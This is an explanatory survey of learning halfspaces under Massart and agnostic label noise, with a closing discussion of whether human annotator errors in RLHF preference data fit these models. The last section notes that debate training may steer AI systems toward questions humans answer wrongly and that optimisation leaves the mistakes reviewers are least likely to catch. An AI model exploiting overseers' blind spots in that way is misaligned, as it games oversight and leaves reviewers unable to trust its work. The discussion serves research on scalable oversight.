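Let γ be the share of inputs on the smaller side of the hyperplane. For any fixed η < 1/2, the 2021 Massart paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives an algorithm that reaches opt + ε in time

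d^O(log(min(1/γ, 1/ε))) · poly(1/ε).

It also gives a statistical query lower bound of d^Ω(log(1/γ)) when γ > ε. If γ is smaller than ε, always predicting the more common label is good enough.

When the hyperplane passes through the origin, the average of y(w\*·x) is at least about 0.8(1 − 2η), so first-degree averages always contain information about w\*. If the hyperplane is away from the origin, an adversary can hide the direction of w\* from these averages. For example, let z = w\*·x, and let the true label be +1 only when z > 2, which holds for 2.3% of inputs. If the adversary flips labels with probability 13.5% where z is negative and nowhere else, the average of y·x is zero. The halfspace must be more lopsided to hide the direction from higher-degree averages too. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that some noise rate below 1/2 hides the direction from averages up to degree k if no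 polynomial of degree k has mean zero and the same sign as the halfspace everywhere. Such a polynomial needs a degree of at least about log(1/γ).

The algorithm looks for a weighting that exposes errors in its current guess. In the same example, suppose it guesses −1 for every label. Weighting each input by e^(4z) turns the distribution of z into a Gaussian with mean 4, which puts 97.7% of the weight where z > 2. At η = 0.4, at least 58% of the weighted labels are then +1, so the guess must be wrong. An agnostic adversary could prevent this by corrupting the labels where z > 2, which are only 2.3% of the total. Since the learner does not know w\*, it solves an eigenvalue problem to search over squares of polynomials of degree about log(1/γ), which can approximate the exponential weight.

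At η = 1/2, even halfspaces through the origin become harder to learn. The goal still makes sense, because opt is only 0.005 if 1% of labels are coin tosses and the rest are correct. But the adversary can now turn every label outside a thin strip into a coin toss, and the strip need not contain the origin. Within such a strip, the true halfspace looks like one with an off-centre hyperplane. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound of d^Ω(log(1/ε)) for this case, and give an algorithm for all halfspaces that runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)) · 2^poly(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is 4.6, while the 1/ε² in the agnostic exponent is 10,000.

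When the Massart noise bound η is above 1/2, the two models are equivalent. Any agnostic problem can be turned into a Massart problem by keeping each label with probability 0.2 and otherwise replacing it with a fair coin toss. Every label then disagrees with any given halfspace with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so the data satisfy the Massart condition with η = 0.6. Each classifier's excess error shrinks only by a factor of five, so an efficient Massart learner at this noise rate would also solve the agnostic problem.

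When one label of a halfspace is much rarer than the other, the location of the noise can matter more than its amount. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) estimates the direction of w\* by averaging only the inputs with the rarer label. Suppose the rarer label belongs to inputs more than 3 units from the origin in one direction, about 0.13% of the data. With clean labels, the average of these inputs has length 3.3 and points in exactly the right direction. If every label flips with probability 10%, nearly 99% of the examples with the rarer label are flipped examples of the common one, and the length of the average falls to 0.035.

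If the flip probability instead falls steadily with distance from the hyperplane, most of the mistakes lie near it and therefore on the correct side of the origin. Their average then helps to identify w\*, even if labels right at the hyperplane are flipped with probability 1/2. When γ is of order ε, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Under random classification noise, the best known efficient method needs about d/ε². For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, these formulas give two million and one billion examples.

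### Checking the assumptions

An algorithm designed for Gaussian inputs may return a poor classifier without warning if the inputs have another distribution. Testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed in 2023, requires the algorithm to test the data and either reject it or output a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier must have error at most opt + ε with high probability, whatever the data distribution. If the inputs are Gaussian, the algorithm must accept with high probability.

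The original definition concerns only the inputs. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends it to the noise and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for halfspaces through the origin with Gaussian inputs and Massart noise at any fixed rate below 1/2.

Their tests certify that no other halfspace f is much better than the learner's halfspace h. Where f and h disagree, exactly one of them matches the label, so f can be better only if h is wrong on more than half of that region. Under Massart noise, a nearly correct h is wrong on only about an η fraction of it. Checking every f separately would take exponential time, so the algorithm cuts the space into strips parallel to h's hyperplane and compares low-degree averages within each strip to their Gaussian values. This bounds the size of the disagreement region and the number of h's mistakes in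 it for all f at once.

At η = 1/2, testable learning is as hard as agnostic learning, with a statistical query lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε²). This holds even if every label is uniformly random, where ordinary learning is trivial because all classifiers have error 1/2. A tester must accept such data and certify that no halfspace has error noticeably below 1/2, so it could distinguish random labels from the hidden patterns used in the agnostic lower bounds, which is hard.

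Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) extend the method to hyperplanes that do not pass through the origin in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*. The exponent of d in their running time is 1/(1 − 2η)² times a power of log(min(1/γ, 1/ε)), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that statistical query algorithms cannot avoid the dependence on 1/(1 − 2η)², even when the hyperplane passes close to the origin. At η = 0.4, this factor in the exponent is 25, whereas ordinary learners for halfspaces through the origin take time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η).

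### Running times side by side

All results in the table assume Gaussian inputs. The entries for testable learning omit logarithmic factors in the exponent, and C is a constant.

| Model | Target | Goal | Noise rate | Best known running time | Statistical query lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massart | Halfspace through the origin | opt + ε | Below 1/2 | poly(d, 1/ε, 1/(1 − 2η)) | – |
| Massart | Any halfspace | opt + ε | Fixed, below 1/2 | d^O(log(min(1/γ, 1/ε))) · poly(1/ε) | d^Ω(log(1/γ)), for γ > ε |
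| Massart | Any halfspace | opt + ε | 1/2 | d^O(log(1/ε)) · 2^poly(1/ε) | d^Ω(log(1/ε)) |
| Massart | ReLU, exact inliers | Exact recovery | Below 1/2 | Polynomial | – |
| Massart, testable | Halfspace through the origin | opt + ε | Fixed, below 1/2 | poly(d, 1/ε) | – |
| Massart, testable | Any halfspace | opt + ε | Below 1/2 | d^O(polylog(min(1/γ, 1/ε))/(1 − 2η)²) · poly(1/ε) | d^Ω(log(1/γ)) for γ > ε; d^Ω(1/(1 − 2η)²) |
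| Massart, testable | Halfspace through the origin | opt + ε | 1/2 | d^O(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |
| Agnostic | Any halfspace | opt + ε | Any | d^O(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |
| Agnostic | Any halfspace | opt_σ + ε | Any | d^O(log(1/ε)/σ²) | d^Ω(1/(σ + ε)² + log(1/ε)) |
| Agnostic | Any halfspace | C·opt + ε | Any | poly(d, 1/ε) | – |
| Agnostic | ReLU | opt + ε, root-mean-square error | Any | d^O(1/ε^(4/3)) | d^Ω(1/ε) |
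| Agnostic | ReLU | C·opt + ε, squared error | Any | Polynomial | – |

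## Do real labelling errors behave like Massart noise?

Real labelling errors can behave like Massart noise if examples are assigned to annotators at random and annotators make mistakes independently. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that annotators often make the same mistakes when producing preference labels for training language models.

### Random assignment in crowdsourcing

The crowdsourcing example that Chen and colleagues use to justify the Massart model depends on random assignment. Suppose the agency sends each of 10,000 examples to a worker drawn at random from a pool of 100, ten of whom are untrustworthy. Each example then has a 10% chance of going to an untrustworthy worker, whatever the input is and whoever labels the other examples. The ten can share a prejudice and coordinate their answers without violating the Massart assumption. If 50 of the examples concern one small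 group of people, the ten workers will label about five of them, and the chance that they label at least half is about one in a trillion.

The other 90 workers also make mistakes. If they mislabel an item with probability e, the probability that its label is wrong can reach 0.1 + 0.9e, which is below 1/2 only if e is below about 44%. The probability of a wrong label will usually differ between items. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider Massart noise more realistic than random classification noise because it allows this variation.

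The agency also has to assign examples one at a time. If it gives each worker a batch of 100 similar examples, such as one hospital's records, the untrustworthy workers control ten whole batches. The agency still assigns the batches at random, but the errors are now clustered in those ten.

### Chosen items and shared mistakes

On a platform where workers choose their own tasks, the ten untrustworthy workers could take all 50 examples about the small group. Even if they still labelled only a tenth of the data, their errors would be agnostic corruption.

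Random assignment doesn't help when most annotators make the same mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples from preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators prefer fluent answers that are wrong. If 60% of annotators would choose the fluent wrong answer to some question, the flip probability is 0.6, which no Massart bound below 1/2 allows. Taking a majority vote raises the error rate to 65% with three annotators and 73% with nine.

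*Label Noise* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the wrong label is the more likely one on an ε share of inputs, then with two classes no learner can guarantee an error on the true labels less than ε/2 above the best possible, even with unlimited data. A learner that ignores the noise and finds the best fit to the labels comes within ε of the best possible error, given enough data and a hypothesis class that contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. Finding that best fit can be computationally hard, as it is in agnostic learning of halfspaces.

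With more than two classes, the correct label only has to be the most common one, so learning can succeed with ten classes even if nearly 90% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues achieved the best results on the CIFAR-N benchmark, a set of small photographs with real human labelling errors, by training a linear classifier on features learned without labels, with no correction for noise. We would expect this result if the correct label is usually still the most common one for everyday photographs.

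Errors can also be correlated across examples. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize, but have not measured, that stressful working conditions shift the judgments of many raters at once. Averaging would not remove a lasting shift in one direction, even if raters were otherwise independent, and correlation between raters would make averaging less effective. For example, if the errors of 1,000 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.01, their average is as precise as that of about 91 independent raters.

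### Experiments with artificial noise

In the 2022 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their regression method, which puts the inputs in radial isotropic position and then applies ℓ1-minimisation. Their synthetic data had 30 dimensions. Half of the inputs lay close to the point (1, 0, ..., 0), and the rest formed 30 clusters, one on each axis at a distance of 30. The adversary flipped the sign of each label in these clusters with probability η and left the other labels unchanged.

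They ran 200 trials at each noise rate, with 120 examples per trial, and counted how often each method recovered w\* exactly. Their method tolerated more noise than ℓ1-minimisation, with or without first scaling every input to unit length. It also needed fewer examples at a noise rate of 0.25.

Plain ℓ1-minimisation did poorly because of how the data were designed. The 60 or so nearby examples are all clean and are enough to determine w\*, but they differ from one another by only about 1/30 in each coordinate. Along most axes, a distant example therefore has about 900 times as much pull as a nearby one. Each distant cluster contains only about two examples, so one or two corruptions can determine a weight. In radial isotropic position, the squared pulls in any direction add up to 120/30 = 4. Two distant examples can supply at most 2 of that total, which gives the clean examples more influence.

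For ReLUs, Diakonikolas and colleagues used 240 examples at a noise rate of 0.4 and replaced the ellipsoid method with gradient descent. Again, recomputing the radial isotropic transformation at every step gave clearly better estimates.

The experiments also used real drug-discovery data with 410 features, 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The adversary multiplied each training label by −100 with probability η, and the score was the share of test examples that the fitted function predicted to within 2. The rescaled method did slightly worse than plain ℓ1-minimisation at very low noise rates, but much better at moderate to high ones. The theorem's sample size is of order d³, which would be about 69 million here even without its other factors, so the method can be useful with far less data than the proof requires.

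In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested Filtertron, their algorithm for finding a single halfspace. They first drew points in the plane from a mixture of two Gaussians and flipped labels only in one region. In 50 runs at each noise rate, with 1,000 training examples each, logistic regression and gradient descent on the LeakyReLU loss did much worse than Filtertron. When every label was equally likely to be flipped, the methods performed about equally well, especially at high noise rates. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also did well under Massart noise.

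The second experiment used the UCI Adult data set, which has 14 attributes for each of 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The adversary chose a target group (African Americans, women or immigrants), left its labels intact, and flipped everyone else's with probability up to 0.4.

This noise hurts the group whose labels are clean. About 12.5% of the African Americans in the data have high incomes, compared with 25% of everyone else. Flipping 40% of everyone else's labels raises their apparent rate to 45%, so being African American looks like much stronger evidence of a low income than it is. All the methods had similar overall accuracy, but Filtertron correctly classified noticeably more of the high earners in each target group than logistic regression or LeakyReLU descent. Random forests were about as good as Filtertron.

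With the demographic attributes hidden from the learner, logistic regression still missed many more African American high earners as the noise increased. LeakyReLU descent no longer failed, and at high noise rates it missed the fewest high earners in the target groups, although its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

In all these experiments, the researchers added the noise themselves by corrupting randomly chosen labels. The results show that the algorithms can work well when the Massart assumption holds, but they are not evidence that real annotators' errors satisfy it.

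### Measurements of preference labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators typically choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If the reward is a linear function of a response's features, learning to predict the choices means learning a halfspace through the origin, where the input is the difference between the two responses' features.

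*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program called Cleanlab to flag likely errors in five preference data sets.

| Data set | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 39.0% |
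| SHP | Humans | 47.8% |

If the SHP figure is right, a Massart bound is of little use for that data set. An average flip probability of 0.478 means η is at least 0.478, so the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² in many sample-size bounds is at least 500. Unless the flip probability is almost the same everywhere, it must exceed 1/2 on some inputs.

These figures are rough because Cleanlab flags labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions. It can flag a correct but unusual label and miss a mistake that annotators make so consistently that the model learns it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that the scores in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback often disagree with a separate reward model, although Cleanlab flagged few labels in either.

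Better evidence comes from tasks with a known correct answer. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the true reward on two data sets in which a simulated robotic hand manipulates a pen. The human labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time on one and 55% on the other. No noise rate below 1/2 can describe these data, and reversing every label would make the labels more accurate. The annotators may have been judging something other than the programmed reward, but a learner that relies on their labels has the same problem in either case.

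Error rates also depend on the task. *When Data is the Algorithm* finds that the better response is easier to identify in coding tasks, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to see. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models guided by humans agreed with trusted labels more than human annotators working without language models did, especially on questions with objective answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the flip probability as a function of the content and the pair of responses. Massart noise allows this kind of variation.

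Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested whether annotators agree with themselves. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and compared the scores that one person gave to two similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. The median annotator's rate was 37%, so a few bad workers do not explain the result. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

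This does not fit the picture of mostly reliable workers with a small untrustworthy minority. Massart noise could still describe the inconsistency if it were random, but the less consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so if the more consistent annotators are right, the original majority was wrong on those. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish which group is right, and it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

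### Sources with different error rates

If some sources are known to be more reliable than others, a learner can use that information. Chaudhuri and colleagues' method discards examples whose probability of corruption exceeds a threshold, and they designed it for crowdsourcing, sensor networks and medical data from several institutions. The learner needs to know these probabilities only to within a constant factor, and can often estimate them that well from the sources' past performance.

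They prove that this method is optimal, up to a constant factor, for estimating the average of values of size at most 1. Suppose a learner has 100 values from a source with a 1% corruption rate and 10,000 from a noisier source. Ignoring constants, the squared error is 0.010 with the first source alone. Adding the second source raises it to 0.040 if that source's rate is 20%, but lowers it to 0.0026 if the rate is 5%.

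The model assumes that the clean values from every source follow the same distribution, so it does not cover a hospital with both worse records and different patients, or questions that are hard for every annotator.

### The case for planning for agnostic corruption

When a language model knows more than its human raters, the raters may all miss the same flaw. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as possible sources of systematic error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead them to make systematic errors when checking the work of more capable models.

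Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that humans are wrong on at most an ε share of questions and that nobody knows which ones, which is close to agnostic corruption. The setting is debate, in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim and humans answer questions along the way. Irving proposes letting the system that opposes the claim rewrite the human answers to an ε share of questions. The claim then wins only if some argument for it survives any set of errors of that size.

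Training may steer debates toward the questions that humans get wrong. Suppose humans are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, always the same ones. If half of the questions in a debate come from that 1%, half of the human answers are wrong. A Massart bound of 1% would rule this out, because it limits the error rate on each question separately. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

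Planning for agnostic corruption can be too pessimistic. In response to Irving's proposal, Wei Dai objected that all the answers relevant to one claim might fall within the ε share, so even a true claim could lose. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide some evidence, and that one could otherwise raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly.

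When correct answers are available, an agnostic bound is much easier to check than a Massart bound. If an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen labels finds 100 errors, the overall error rate is probably between 8% and 12%. But a region with 0.1% of the data will contribute only about one label to the audit, which is far too few to estimate the flip probability there.

Statistical tests cannot replace such an audit. The tests that Goel and colleagues developed for Massart noise use only the inputs and the observed labels. If every annotator prefers the longer answer, a classifier based on length fits the labels perfectly, so the data look free of noise.
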